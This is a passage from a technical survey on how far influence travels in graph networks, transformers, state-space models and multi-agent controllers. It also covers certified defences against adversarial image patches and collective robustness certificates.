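| BORF | adds edges where curvature is low, removes them where it is high | −2.4 | +1.2% |
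| FoSR | adds edges across sparse cuts between large parts of the graph | −1.4 | +5.6% |
| SDRF | adds edges around the most negatively curved edges | −1.3 | +1.4% |
| GTR | adds edges that lower total resistance | +0.2 | +4.8% |

DIGL reduced over-squashing the most, but it also reduced accuracy. Saber and Salehi-Abari suggest that it adds so many edges that it erases the graph's original structure and makes the nodes' vectors nearly identical, a problem known as *over-smoothing*. With FoSR, larger reductions in over-squashing correlated moderately with larger gains in accuracy. In node classification, most datasets had little over-squashing to begin with, rewiring often increased it, and changes in accuracy were unrelated to changes in over-squashing. Saber and Salehi-Abari conclude that rewiring is most likely to help when over-squashing is substantial and the changes to the graph are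 limited.

The comparison gives causal evidence only about how rewiring affects the measure. The measure's link to accuracy is a correlation, based on accuracy figures from earlier papers that varied widely between architectures.

The measure is also questionable for distant pairs. As layers are added, every node's share of influence settles at a constant, so a distant node's share usually starts small and rises. In a row of three nodes, each also counted as its own neighbour, one end's share of the influence on the other end rises from 1/5 after two layers to 1/4 after three. Because this share rises, the measure doesn't count the most distant pair as over-squashed. It also assigns the strongest over-squashing to two collections of social networks that are on average less than two steps across, and almost none to a citation network 28 steps across.

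Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, argue that over-squashing matters less in practice than the attention it receives suggests, because the relevant information is often within a few steps. Designs meant to reduce it brought no significant gains in their experiments. Extending the network's reach by adding layers did not help on Cora either. A standard network's accuracy fell from 77.1% with two layers to 31.9% with 64, while GCNII, a design that prevents over-smoothing, scored 76.3% at both depths.

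If only some pairs of nodes need to exchange information, improving the connectivity of the whole graph is a poor goal. *Pair-Centric Graph Rewiring for Over-Squashing via Optimal Transport-Guided Communication Alignment* (2026) estimates how much each pair needs to exchange and adjusts the graph where that need is high and the bound on influence is low. A low bound identifies pairs that cannot communicate well over the existing edges. Raising the bound removes this limit, but the network still has to learn to use the new route.

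## Attention and the influence of distant tokens

A transformer also passes messages between components, but it computes the strength of each link from the input text. With full attention, every token in a language model attends to every earlier token in every layer. All earlier tokens are therefore one step away in the coupling graph, so a bound based on graph distance is the same for the previous token as for one ten thousand tokens back. Any decay in influence with distance must come from the attention weights.

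An attention layer multiplies each token's vector x_i by three learned matrices to get a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The score s_ij of token j for token i is the product q_i·k_j, usually divided by a constant. The *softmax* function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1,

p_ij = e^(s_ij) / Σ_k e^(s_ik),

and the layer's output for token i is Σ_j p_ij v_j. Transformers run several such *heads* side by side and add the results to the token's vector.

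A change in token j affects this output by altering the value v_j, which is weighted by p_ij, and by altering the score s_ij, which shifts attention weight between token j and all the other tokens.

### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Each attention score is a product of two inputs, so when one input is large, a small change in the other changes the score a lot. Suppose each token is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value, and a token with value x attends to itself and two others with values B and −B. At x = 0, all three weights are 1/3 and the output is 0. Raising x slightly moves weight from −B to B at a rate proportional to B, and the two values are 2B apart, so the effect on the output grows as B². The derivative at x = 0 is (1 + 2B²)/3, which is 67 for B = 10 and 6,667 for B = 100. Since B can be arbitrarily large, no finite Lipschitz constant holds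 for all inputs.

A constant does exist if the inputs are bounded. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, proves that for one head it is at most

‖W_O‖ ‖W_V‖ (1 + 2dB² ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ / √d_h),

where B now limits the root-mean-square size of every token's vector, d is the length of that vector and d_h the length of the query. The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V produce the query, key and value, and W_O processes the head's output. With d = d_h = 64 and all four norms equal to 1, the bound is 17 for B = 1 and 65 for B = 2.

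The bound does not depend on the length of the text, because Emadi measures a change by its size in the worst-affected token, and an average of values cannot change more than the value that changes most. Converting to the Euclidean norm over all n tokens can increase the bound by a factor of up to √n.

Most transformers apply layer normalisation before attention, which keeps B bounded however large the stored vectors become. But normalisation can also amplify small differences, because it divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is the variance of the vector's entries and ε is a small constant. Its Lipschitz constant can therefore be as high as 1/√ε, which is about 316 at the common setting ε = 10^−5.

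### How far the weights can shift

Emadi also calculates the sensitivity of the softmax exactly. Suppose every score may rise or fall by a small amount δ. The absolute changes in the weights then add up to at most θδ, with

θ = 4 × the largest value of P(1 − P),

where P is the combined weight of any subset of the tokens. The worst change raises all the scores in a subset that holds about half the weight and lowers all the others.

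Sensitivity therefore depends on how evenly the weights can be split into two groups, which is not the same as how spread out they are. The weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 are uneven, but one large and one small weight add up to exactly half the total, so θ reaches its maximum of 1. θ is small only when one token has nearly all the weight. A token with weight 0.9 gives θ = 0.36, and one with weight 0.99 gives θ = 0.04.

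Early in three training runs of language models with 774 million parameters, attention became much more concentrated, and the average largest weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174. Yet at every layer and checkpoint that Emadi sampled, θ stayed close to 1 for at least half of the tokens. The formula implies this, because θ is always at least 1 minus the square of the largest weight, and 1 − 0.174² is about 0.97.

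These figures describe a coordinated change in all the scores. If only one score changes by δ, the absolute changes in the weights add up to 2p(1 − p)δ, where p is that token's weight. For one of 1,000 equally weighted tokens, this is about 0.002δ. A layer can therefore be almost as sensitive as possible to its whole input but barely respond to a change in any one token.

### The dilution argument

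In 2020, Michael Hahn used this observation to derive a limit on what transformers can compute. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) restates the result that, in a transformer without layer normalisation, changing one of n tokens changes the output at any other position by at most order 1/n.

For one layer the proof is short. If all scores lie between −S and S, no weight exceeds e^(2S)/n. Let V be the largest length of any value vector. Delete token j and rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1. The output moves by p_ij times the distance between v_j and the average of the other values, which is at most 2V p_ij. Putting the changed token in its place moves the output again, by at most 2V times its new weight. The whole replacement therefore moves the output by at most

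4V e^(2S) / n.

In the next layer, the changed token still differs by an amount that doesn't shrink with n, but its attention weight is of order 1/n. All the other tokens have changed by order 1/n, and so has any average of them. The total change in each of the other tokens is therefore still of order 1/n. The same holds after any fixed number of layers, although the constant factor grows with each layer.

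The multiplier grows quickly with S. With V = 1 and S = 1, the one-layer bound is about 30/n, or 0.03 for a text of 1,000 tokens. With S = 5, it is about 88,000/n. Two averages of vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the bound for S = 5 is informative only when the text is longer than about 44,000 tokens.

The argument limits the influence of the adjacent token as much as that of the first token, so it describes dilution among many tokens rather than locality.

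The bound's best-known application is *parity*, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Flipping any bit must reverse the answer, but the bound implies that one flip changes the output less as the string grows. Transformers do struggle to learn parity, and solutions learned on short strings fail on longer ones. But the same bound implies that they should also struggle to report the first bit of a string, and they learn that task well.

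### Sharp attention and layer normalisation

One premise, that the scores are small, fails in practice. If one token's score exceeds all the others by a, its weight is e^a/(e^a + n − 1). With a = 5, this is 0.13 among 1,000 tokens and 0.0015 among 100,000, so the weight is still diluted. With a = 20, the weight is 99.8% even among a million tokens. The 1/n law still holds for such a head in long enough texts, but no current text is long enough for it to matter. Letting the scores grow with the logarithm of n removes the limit, since a lead of 2 ln n gives a weight of about 1 − 1/n.

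Layer normalisation, which the proof excludes, can also undo the dilution. With ε = 0, it turns (1/n, −1/n) into (1, −1) for every n. David Chiang and Peter Cholak used this in 2022 to construct a transformer that computes parity for inputs of any length. They could not obtain such a solution by training.

Hahn and Rofin explain the gap between what transformers can express and what they learn. They use a task's average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that change the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. It is n for parity and 1 for the first-bit task. They prove a lower bound on the average squared amplification by layer normalisation, multiplied by a constant that depends on the weights. The bound is roughly the average sensitivity divided by √(n ln n). For parity, the bound is 33 at n = 10,000 and 269 at n = 1,000,000, so longer strings need more amplification.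 The first-bit task does not require this growth.

Strong amplification makes a network sensitive to small changes in its weights. If the network is wide enough for its depth and computes parity with outputs of 1 and −1, then on long enough strings even a tiny random change to its weights alters the output by a mean squared amount of about 1 or more. To learn parity on such strings, gradient descent would have to find an isolated point in weight space and stay there. Dilution therefore makes it hard for a transformer to depend on very many tokens at once, but it does not prevent strong dependence on a few tokens, however far back they are.

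### Stacked sliding windows

Many models save computation by using *sliding-window attention* in some layers, where each token attends only to itself and the W − 1 tokens before it. This makes distance in the coupling graph meaningful again. Structural reach grows by W − 1 tokens per layer, but Guangxuan Xiao argued in the MIT HAN Lab post *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* (2025) that effective reach remains of order W at any depth. *what i've been reading* (2025), a blog's account of the post, sets out the derivation.

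The derivation first leaves out residual connections and assumes that every token averages equally over a window of W tokens. Each layer then carries influence back by 0 to W − 1 positions, with every distance equally likely. After L layers, the total distance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.29W√L, and the post uses twice this standard deviation as the effective range.

But the standard deviation gives the width of the curve, not its position. In an image network the patches extend to both sides, so the curve stays centred on the output. A language model's window extends only backwards, so the centre moves back by (W − 1)/2 tokens with every layer. With W = 100 and ten layers, the centre is 495 tokens back and the standard deviation is 91. The formula gives a range of 183 tokens, but less than 0.1% of the influence comes from tokens within that range.

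The claim that depth doesn't help depends on the residual connections. Suppose each layer keeps a share α of a token's vector and takes the remaining 1 − α from the average over the window. Covering a distance d takes at least d/W hops, and each hop has weight 1 − α. The post therefore bounds the influence by a constant times (1 − α)^(d/W). With α = 0.9, this factor is 1% at a distance of 2W, regardless of the number of layers.

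That is correct for one path whose hops happen in specified layers. But k hops can happen in any k of the L layers, so the total weight of all paths with k hops is

C(L, k) (1 − α)^k α^(L−k).

These are the probabilities of k successes in L independent trials. The average number of hops is L(1 − α), and each covers (W − 1)/2 tokens on average, so the mean distance is about L(1 − α)W/2, which grows in proportion to depth. The table gives the results for α = 0.9 and a wide window.

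| Layers | Average number of hops | Mean distance | Influence from beyond 2W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5W | 1.6% |
| 32 | 3.2 | 1.6W | 31% |
| 100 | 10 | 5W | 97% |

At W = 100 and 100 layers, a single token 500 positions back has an influence of about 0.002, while the factor in the bound is 0.00001. For the bound to hold, the constant multiplying that factor would have to exceed 200 and grow further with depth.

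Yang warns against the same mistake with a simpler case, in which every layer averages each token with its immediate predecessor. After twenty layers, each path from the token ten places back has a weight of about one in a million, but there are 184,756 such paths, and together they carry 18% of the influence. In general, the token m places back has an influence of about 1/√(πm) after 2m layers, which decays far more slowly than an exponential. Yang points out that an exponential law needs assumptions about contraction and the number of paths.

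Xiao's conclusion holds if the total weight given to attention, L(1 − α), stays bounded as layers are added. With α = 1 − 1/L, for example, influence makes one hop on average however deep the network is. At the opposite extreme, if every token attends only to the token W − 1 places back and ignores its own vector, influence travels the full structural reach without fading, as in the shift register.

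Trained models might still make little use of relayed information. Yang discusses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a language model that discards the states of its sliding-window layers and later rebuilds them. Rebuilding them exactly would require reprocessing about twenty extra windows of text, one for each layer in the relevant half of the model. The model reprocesses only the latest window, and its developers report little loss of quality. But the model also keeps a separate record of the whole text, so the sliding windows are not its only source of distant information.

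Yang also trained a 20-layer model that used only sliding windows of 128 tokens. Averaged over distances from 8 to 6,144 tokens, it picked the right one of four candidate words 54% of the time, compared with 70% for full attention. Replacing five of its layers with full attention raised the score to 76%. Some of the distances were beyond the window-only model's structural reach, so its average doesn't measure how quickly influence faded within that reach.

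### Direct and indirect paths

With more than one layer, full attention also relays information. A token can influence a later one directly or through the tokens between them. Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, bound the Jacobian block from token s to token d over r layers by

C^r × entry (d, s) of the product of the matrices I + A,

with one matrix A of attention weights per layer. The constant C depends on the learned matrices. This is the sum over paths again, with the identity matrix standing for the residual connection.

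A token's attention weights control only what it receives directly from other tokens. Suppose the third token gives almost no weight to the first and a weight of 0.5 to the second, and the second gives a weight of 0.5 to the first. After two layers, the third token still receives a quarter of its content from the first. It cannot exclude that part without also excluding the rest of the second token's content. Lee and Clark therefore lower a token's attention to earlier tokens that resemble its immediate predecessor, on the assumption that the predecessor already carries their content. They report consistent improvements in language modelling and retrieval.

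### Drift toward the first token

The indirect paths give more influence to the start of the text. The influence on a token can be traced backwards through the layers as a random walk, which at each layer stays put or moves to an earlier token, with probabilities equal to the attention weights. The first token can attend only to itself, so a walk that reaches it stays there.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that without residual connections all the influence ends up at the first token. They assume that the query and key matrices are bounded and that the products of the value matrices don't grow without limit. Every attention weight then stays above some ε > 0, and after t layers the share of token j, for j > 1, is at most

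C (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t.

Under uniform attention, where every token averages itself and all earlier tokens equally, the walk's expected distance from the first token halves at each layer. For a walk starting at token 1,001, this distance falls from 1,000 to below 0.001 after twenty layers, so at least 99.9% of the influence comes from the first token.

Wu and colleagues prove the same convergence for sliding-window attention, at a slower rate that depends on the ratio of the text's length to the window length W. In that setting, with enough layers, the output depends almost entirely on the beginning of the text rather than on the last few windows.

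Deep language models do not collapse in this way, and Wu and colleagues left the discrepancy as an open problem. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds the residual connections by replacing each attention matrix A with (1 − λ)I + λA, where λ is the relative strength of attention in that layer. Under similar assumptions, all influence still converges to the first token if the sum of λ over all layers is infinite, but every token keeps some influence on its own later states if the sum is finite. A constant λ makes the sum infinite, so residual connections of constant strength only delay the collapse.

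The delay can be long enough to matter in a real model. With uniform attention and λ = 0.1, the expected distance from the first token shrinks by only 5% per layer. A walk that starts at token 1,001 is still 158 tokens from the first token on average after 36 layers, and it needs about 270 layers to concentrate as much as the walk without residual connections did in 20.

At a finite depth, the causal mask increases the influence of tokens near the beginning of the text, and residual connections preserve the influence of those near the end. Many positional encodings, which represent each token's position, also give recent tokens more influence. ALiBi, for example, subtracts from each attention score an amount proportional to the token's distance, so within a single layer the attention weights fall exponentially with distance if the scores are otherwise equal. Together, these effects often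 produce a U-shaped profile, with the least influence in the middle of the text.

### Testing the theory of position bias

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared this theory with measurements in 30 combinations of models and datasets, using ten models with between 3 and 176 billion parameters. To measure influence, they took the gradient of the predicted next token's probability with respect to each input token and averaged its size over many texts. The texts in the main tests were 256 tokens long. They estimated λ for each layer from the sizes of the vectors before and after attention, without using the measured influence.

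The gap between the predicted and measured profiles was measured as a Wasserstein distance, where 1 is the full length of the text. The average gap was 0.62 for the theory without residual connections, 0.60 with λ fixed at one half, and 0.09 with the estimated values. On a text of 256 tokens, 0.09 corresponds to moving the influence by an average of 23 positions, compared with 158 for 0.62. With the estimated values, the gap ranged from 0.02 for MPT-30B to 0.15 for MPT-7B.

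For the models with ALiBi, the prediction used only the mask, the positional slopes and the estimated λ, not the content of the text. Its success is therefore good evidence that much of the average profile comes from the architecture. The other models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on position. For these, the researchers had to use average contributions measured on real text, which makes the test less independent. They also rescaled the attention branches in six models, and the theory predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons.

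A particular token's influence in a particular text can differ from the average profile. A name on the first page may strongly affect one sentence and have no effect on the next, and averaging over a thousand texts hides both cases. Herasimchyk and colleagues also leave open whether the U shape causes the *lost-in-the-middle* effect, in which models do worse at retrieving facts from the middle of a long text.

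### How much distant text matters

How useful distant tokens are to a model depends partly on the text it learns from. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measures how strongly pairs of tokens depend on each other at each *lag*, the number of positions between them. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, this dependence follows a power law over a wide range of lags. In WikiText, which is taken from Wikipedia, two successive power laws fit better, with the first holding up to a lag of about 32 tokens.

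If the influence of tokens in a model also followed a power law, it would have no decay length. If it fell as 1/lag, a token 1,000 places back would have a tenth of the influence of one 100 places back. An exponential that fell by a factor of e every 100 tokens would reduce the influence by a factor of about 8,000 over the same distance. Under the 1/lag law, the tokens between 1,000 and 10,000 places back would also have as much total influence as those between 100 and 1,000, because there are ten times as many of them and each has about a tenth of the influence. The text as a whole can therefore matter over a much longer distance than any single token does.

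Correlation and influence are different, however. If each word depends only on the previous one, distant words can still be correlated, but a perfect predictor would use only the last word. The Jacobian holds the other tokens fixed, so it measures what a distant token adds beyond them. Therefore, when correlations decay slowly with distance, influence may also decay slowly, but it need not.

Yang measured how much distant text helps a trained model predict the next token. Cutting the context from about 8,000 tokens to 128 raised the prediction loss of a model with full attention by 0.21 per token, so the typical probability it gave the correct next token fell by about 19%.

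Evidence also suggests that the text determines which tokens matter. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, prove that two sufficiently smooth models with nearly the same predictions must have similar Jacobians. In the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, they compared each token's total influence on later outputs with the attention it received, after removing the average effect of position. The rank correlation was 0.64 within a document and 0.02 between documents. Influence patterns in Mamba and RWKV-4, which have no attention, also agreed with transformers' attention patterns on the same text. Since these comparisons remove the effect of position, they don't show how fast influence falls with distance.

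### Attention inside a feedback loop

Architecture can also set the decay law directly. *Sessa* (Horbatko, 2026) derives this law for three designs under conditions where none of them can pick out the relevant tokens.

For ordinary attention, the condition is that all scores lie within a fixed range. Every token visible at position t then has a weight of order 1/t. For a token near the start of the text, t is about equal to the lag ℓ, so its influence falls as 1/ℓ. This decline is due to dilution, as in Hahn's argument. Attention is spread over more tokens as t grows, so the weight on the immediately preceding token also falls as 1/t.

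In Mamba, a state-space model, each step multiplies the stored influence by e^(−aΔ), where a > 0 is a fixed rate and the model computes the step size Δ ≥ 0 from the current token. The model can preserve stored information by keeping Δ close to zero, which Horbatko calls freezing time. If Δ averages at least c > 0 over every relevant stretch of tokens, the influence of a token ℓ steps back is at most a constant times e^(−acℓ).

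Horbatko's own design, Sessa, puts attention inside a recurrent loop. Its output at position t is

s_t = f_t + γ_t Σ_(j<t) α_tj s_j,

where f_t is the result of ordinary attention, the α_tj are a second set of attention weights over earlier outputs, and the gain γ_t lies between −1 and 1. A change in f at one position can reach a later output in one hop or through any number of outputs in between. If α_tj is at most c/t, the gain is at most γ in size and cγ is below 1, then the influence at lag ℓ is at most a constant times ℓ^(−β), with β = 1 − cγ.

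The table compares how the designs respond to a change at the first position. It assumes uniform attention weights, a Mamba factor of 0.95 per step and a constant Sessa gain of 0.5, which gives β = 0.5.

| Design | Decay law | Lag 100 | Lag 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse attention | 1/ℓ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Mamba, without freezing time | exponential | 0.006 | 10^−223 |
| Sessa | 1/√ℓ | 0.056 | 0.0056 |

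Sessa's loop is stable even though the influence of earlier inputs fades slowly. The entries in each row of its feedback matrix add up to 0.5, so by the Neumann series the loop at most doubles the size of its input. In the equilibrium bound, row sums below 1 implied exponential decay because components acted only on their neighbours. That step of the proof fails for Sessa because every output acts directly on all later ones.

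Sessa's advantage over diffuse attention depends on the token's position as well as the lag. In the uniform example, counting both the attention that produces f and the loop, token τ influences output t about √(t/τ) times as strongly in Sessa as in a single diffuse attention layer. For the output at position 10,000, the influence of token 100 is ten times as strong, while that of token 9,000 is only about 5% stronger.

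In Horbatko's experiments with matched architectures and training budgets, Sessa did best on the long-context benchmarks and remained competitive on short texts. The theorems, however, compare it with transformers and Mamba models that cannot select which tokens to use. With selection, a transformer that scores the right token 20 above all the others gives it nearly all the attention weight at any distance, and a Mamba layer that holds Δ at zero keeps its state unchanged.

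## Robustness and privacy guarantees that rest on local influence

Dividing a classifier's margin by its Lipschitz constant shows how small an input change must be to guarantee that the prediction stays the same. But a sticker on a traffic sign can change the pixels it covers by any amount, so a guarantee against such an *adversarial patch* has to rely on the patch's small area. If influence is local, the patch can corrupt only a small part of the evidence, and the rest can outweigh it.

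### Counting the features a patch can touch

Suppose a network computes features from square windows r pixels wide, and neighbouring windows start s pixels apart. An attacker controls a square patch p pixels wide. Along one axis, a window overlaps the patch only if it starts at one of p + r − 1 positions, from r − 1 pixels before the patch to the patch's last pixel. At most (p + r − 1)/s windows, rounded up, start there. In two dimensions, the patch therefore touches at most

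N = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉²

features, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With r = 17 and s = 8, an image 224 pixels wide has 26² = 676 windows. A patch 32 pixels wide, which covers 2% of the image, touches at most 6² = 36 of them.

If each feature votes for one class, the patch can at worst switch N votes from the leading class to the runner-up. It therefore cannot change the prediction if the lead exceeds 2N, or 72 votes in this example. The window here is a feature's whole structural reach, not just its effective receptive field.

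In ResNet-50, an ordinary network, each feature has a window 483 pixels wide, so a small patch lies in the windows of most features. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked this network with patches covering 3% of each image from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The share of local features that pointed to a wrong class rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, but the share of wrong final answers reached 99.9%. The network averages its features, so a few extreme values can outweigh all the others. A defence therefore needs both small windows and a limit on how much each feature can contribute.

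Clipped BagNet, an early defence, caps the contribution of each small window. Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced derandomized smoothing in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*. This method classifies an image many times, each time keeping one narrow column and blanking out the rest, and counts the votes. In an image 32 pixels wide, a 5-pixel patch touches only 8 of the 32 possible columns of width 4. Because the method tries every column, the vote count has no sampling error. For 5-pixel patches on CIFAR-10, it reached a *certified accuracy* of 57.6%, the share of test images it classified correctly with proof that no such patch could change the answer. An earlier method, which passed ranges of possible values through the network, reached 30.3%.

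PatchGuard removes windows with suspiciously strong evidence for one class. If an attacker uses large values, the defence removes them, and small values have little effect. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) calls this guarantee brittle because it disappears for patches even slightly larger than the defence assumes.

### Covering the patch

Defences that rely on small receptive fields fail if the network has global attention, which lets a patch influence every feature. Derandomized smoothing avoids this problem by blanking out pixels before they reach the classifier, but each vote uses only a narrow strip of the image. PatchCleanser (2022) also hides pixels first and works with any architecture, but it leaves most of the image visible. It uses a set of masks, at least one of which covers the whole patch, wherever it is. For a patch p pixels wide and masks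 that start s pixels apart, a mask width of p + s − 1 pixels is enough.

The classifier first labels the image under each mask. If the labels disagree, PatchCleanser takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every possible second mask in turn. If the minority label stays the same under every second mask, PatchCleanser returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose it does, and an attacker adds a patch. The mask that covers the patch makes the attacked image identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the label is correct and stays correct under any second mask. If some other mask gives a wrong label, the defense rejects that label, because adding a second mask that covers the patch restores the correct one.

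Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, compared these defences on ImageNet with patches covering 2% of the image.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| Derandomized smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard, best version | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask with a vision transformer | 84.5% | 75.5% |

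CertMask's 75.5% is the highest reported figure, but its proof has a gap. The method uses only one round of masks, arranged so that six of them cover any patch. When labels disagree, it returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none. Suppose there are 100 masks, and the attacker makes 93 of the 94 that miss the patch give the same wrong label. The correct label then appears seven times, six from the masks that cover the patch and one from the remaining mask, so the method returns the wrong majority label. Lyu and colleagues prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that this case is impossible.

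PatchCleanser's figures don't have this gap. Better training on partly hidden images raises its certified accuracy to 64.9%, with 82.4% accuracy on clean images. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured 53.4% certified accuracy for PatchCURE, a faster successor, using a different transformer. Three defences based on smoothing had certified accuracy of 38% to 41% and were about 10 points less accurate on clean images.

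Masking works only if the evidence for the right answer is spread across the image. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of German traffic sign images with normally trained classifiers. A single mask could hide the digits that distinguish a speed limit of 30 from one of 80. With 36 masks, a certificate required 666 correct predictions, and a few failures in the centre prevented almost every image from being certified. Training on images hidden by the same pairs of masks raised certified accuracy to between 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered the defended classifiers' accuracy on clean signs by 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points.

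PatchCleanser's certificate also assumes that the checked image is clean, but a deployed system may receive one that already has a patch. Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual check can never certify an image whose patch has fooled the classifier, because the mask that covers the patch changes the label. Their method tests up to four masks at once to allow for a second patch. With 16-pixel patches on ImageNet, it returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the images that had fooled the classifier. On clean images it certified 57.8%, compared with 63.5% for PatchCURE. These methods can fail completely when patches are larger or more numerous. For example, PatchCURE certified no image against two patches 48 pixels wide.

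Weaker guarantees are easier to certify. A defence can guarantee that it will detect a harmful patch without recovering the correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified accuracy for detection only 0.5 to 5.8 points below clean accuracy on three datasets. A defence can also guarantee that the correct label stays among the top few predictions. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that such a method still certified 29.9% to 57.3% of samples when the patch was 96 pixels wide.

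### One budget for many predictions

Some networks make many predictions from one input, such as a label for every pixel of an image or every node of a graph. Certifying each prediction separately allows for an attacker who changes the input differently for each one, but a real attacker has to choose a single change for all of them.

Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions, each input can affect only ten of them, and an attacker can change five inputs. If one change is enough to break a prediction, certifying each prediction separately guarantees none of them, because the attacker can reach any given one. But five changes can reach at most 50 predictions, so at least 950 survive. If breaking a prediction takes three changes among the inputs it depends on, the attacker can break at most 16 (50/3, rounded down), so at least 984 survive.

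Schuchardt and colleagues introduced this *collective certificate* in 2021. It combines a separate certificate for each prediction with information about which predictions each input can reach, then searches for the change that breaks the most predictions. The exact search is an integer program. Allowing fractional choices makes it easier to solve and can only overestimate the damage, so the guarantee remains valid. On Citeseer, a citation network, the method raised the average number of certifiable feature changes from 7 to 351.

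Locality does not help the method if every input can affect every prediction, as in a network with global attention. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) handles this case by making distant influence weak rather than requiring it to be zero. Ordinary *randomized smoothing* runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. The localized version uses different noise for each prediction, typically adding more to the inputs that matter less to that prediction.

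With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ_i on input i, a prediction that wins with probability q > 1/2 cannot change as long as

Σ_i (δ_i/σ_i)² < z²,

where δ_i is the change in input i and z is the number that a standard bell curve stays below with probability q. More noise on an input therefore reduces the effect of changing it.

For example, suppose an image is divided into two halves, and the predictions for each half use noise of 0.25 on their own half and 1 on the other. Suppose also that every prediction has z = 2 (q = 0.977). An attacker with a total Euclidean budget of 0.6 can break any one prediction by concentrating the whole change in its half, so certificates computed separately guarantee none of the predictions. If a and b are the squared changes in the two halves, breaking predictions in both halves requires 16a + b ≥ 4 and a + 16b ≥ 4. Adding these gives a + b ≥ 8/17, or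 about 0.47. The squared budget is only 0.36, so at least half of the predictions survive.

The earlier collective certificate is a special case in which distant inputs have no effect. Localized smoothing works with any architecture, but the noise removes information. If a pixel's label depends on something far away, heavy noise there will lower accuracy. The method must also estimate the probabilities from random samples, so the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty. Using many noise patterns requires many more runs of the network.

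### Agents that need only their neighbourhood

Local influence can also simplify control. In a network of traffic lights or power stations, each light or station can be treated as an agent that chooses actions to increase future rewards. An agent's *value function* gives its expected total reward, counting a reward t steps ahead at γ^t of its full size, with γ below 1. In principle this function depends on the state and action of every agent, so the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of agents.

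Qu, Wierman and Li showed that agents can often ignore distant ones. Their *exponential decay property* holds if changing all states and actions more than k hops away changes an agent's value function by at most cρ^(k+1), with ρ below 1. The property follows from discounting alone when each agent's next state depends only on its own action and its neighbours' states, and each agent chooses actions from its own state. A change more than k hops away then cannot affect the agent's reward until step k + 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the later rewards can differ by at most

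γ^(k+1) + γ^(k+2) + ⋯ = γ^(k+1)/(1 − γ).

An agent can therefore learn a value function that depends only on the k-hop neighbourhood, with everything else fixed at arbitrary values, and the error will stay within this bound. At γ = 0.9, the bound falls below 1% of the largest possible value at k = 43. At γ = 0.99, this takes 458 hops, which is more than the width of most networks.

Weak interactions shorten the distance. If each row of the Dobrushin matrix sums to at most α, the chance that a change still matters after t steps is at most α^t, and γα replaces γ in the bound. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.8, ten hops are enough for the same 1%. But even ten hops can be too many for an exact table of values. A ten-hop neighbourhood contains 221 agents on a square grid. On a line it contains only 21, but these have about two million joint states if each agent has two states. If all agents share a radio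 channel or budget, they are all within a hop or two of each other, and the benefit of locality disappears.

*Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks* (Detering, Grell and Meyer-Brandis, 2026) builds locality into the policy. In its example, a regulator decides how much capital to inject into a banking system and how to divide it among the banks. A graph network with K layers scores each bank using only the banks and debts within K hops of it.

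They also apply the product bound to errors in the banks' data. Each layer contributes the same factor, which is the largest activation slope times the largest weight-matrix norm times the norm of the step that combines a bank's data with its neighbours'. Suppose every bank has ten debtors and ten creditors, all debts have size 1, and the largest slope and weight norm are both 1. Over two layers, the bound is 201 if the network adds up neighbours' data and 3 if it averages them.

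The bound for the whole policy is looser because it also grows with the square root of the number of banks. With averaging, 200 banks and output weights of norm 1, a change of size 0.01 in the data can shift the probability of any joint action by at most 0.42. In the experiments, averaging did not consistently improve performance.

The policy bound holds only while the set of permitted actions stays the same. A bank that becomes insolvent loses its eligibility for support, so an arbitrarily small change in its assets can make the policy jump. With averaging, the theorem also excludes adding or removing debts.

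Restricting the regulator to local information reduced performance only slightly in most of the small test networks, where one layer did about as well as two. But policies of this type must give equal scores to banks with identical surroundings. In one test network, two such banks were in danger, and saving either would have prevented a general collapse, but the budget was enough for only one. The best learned policies split the budget equally and scored −12.47, while a simple rule that gave everything to one bank scored −1.53. More layers would not help, because the two banks' surroundings are identical at every distance.

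### Privacy in deep graph networks

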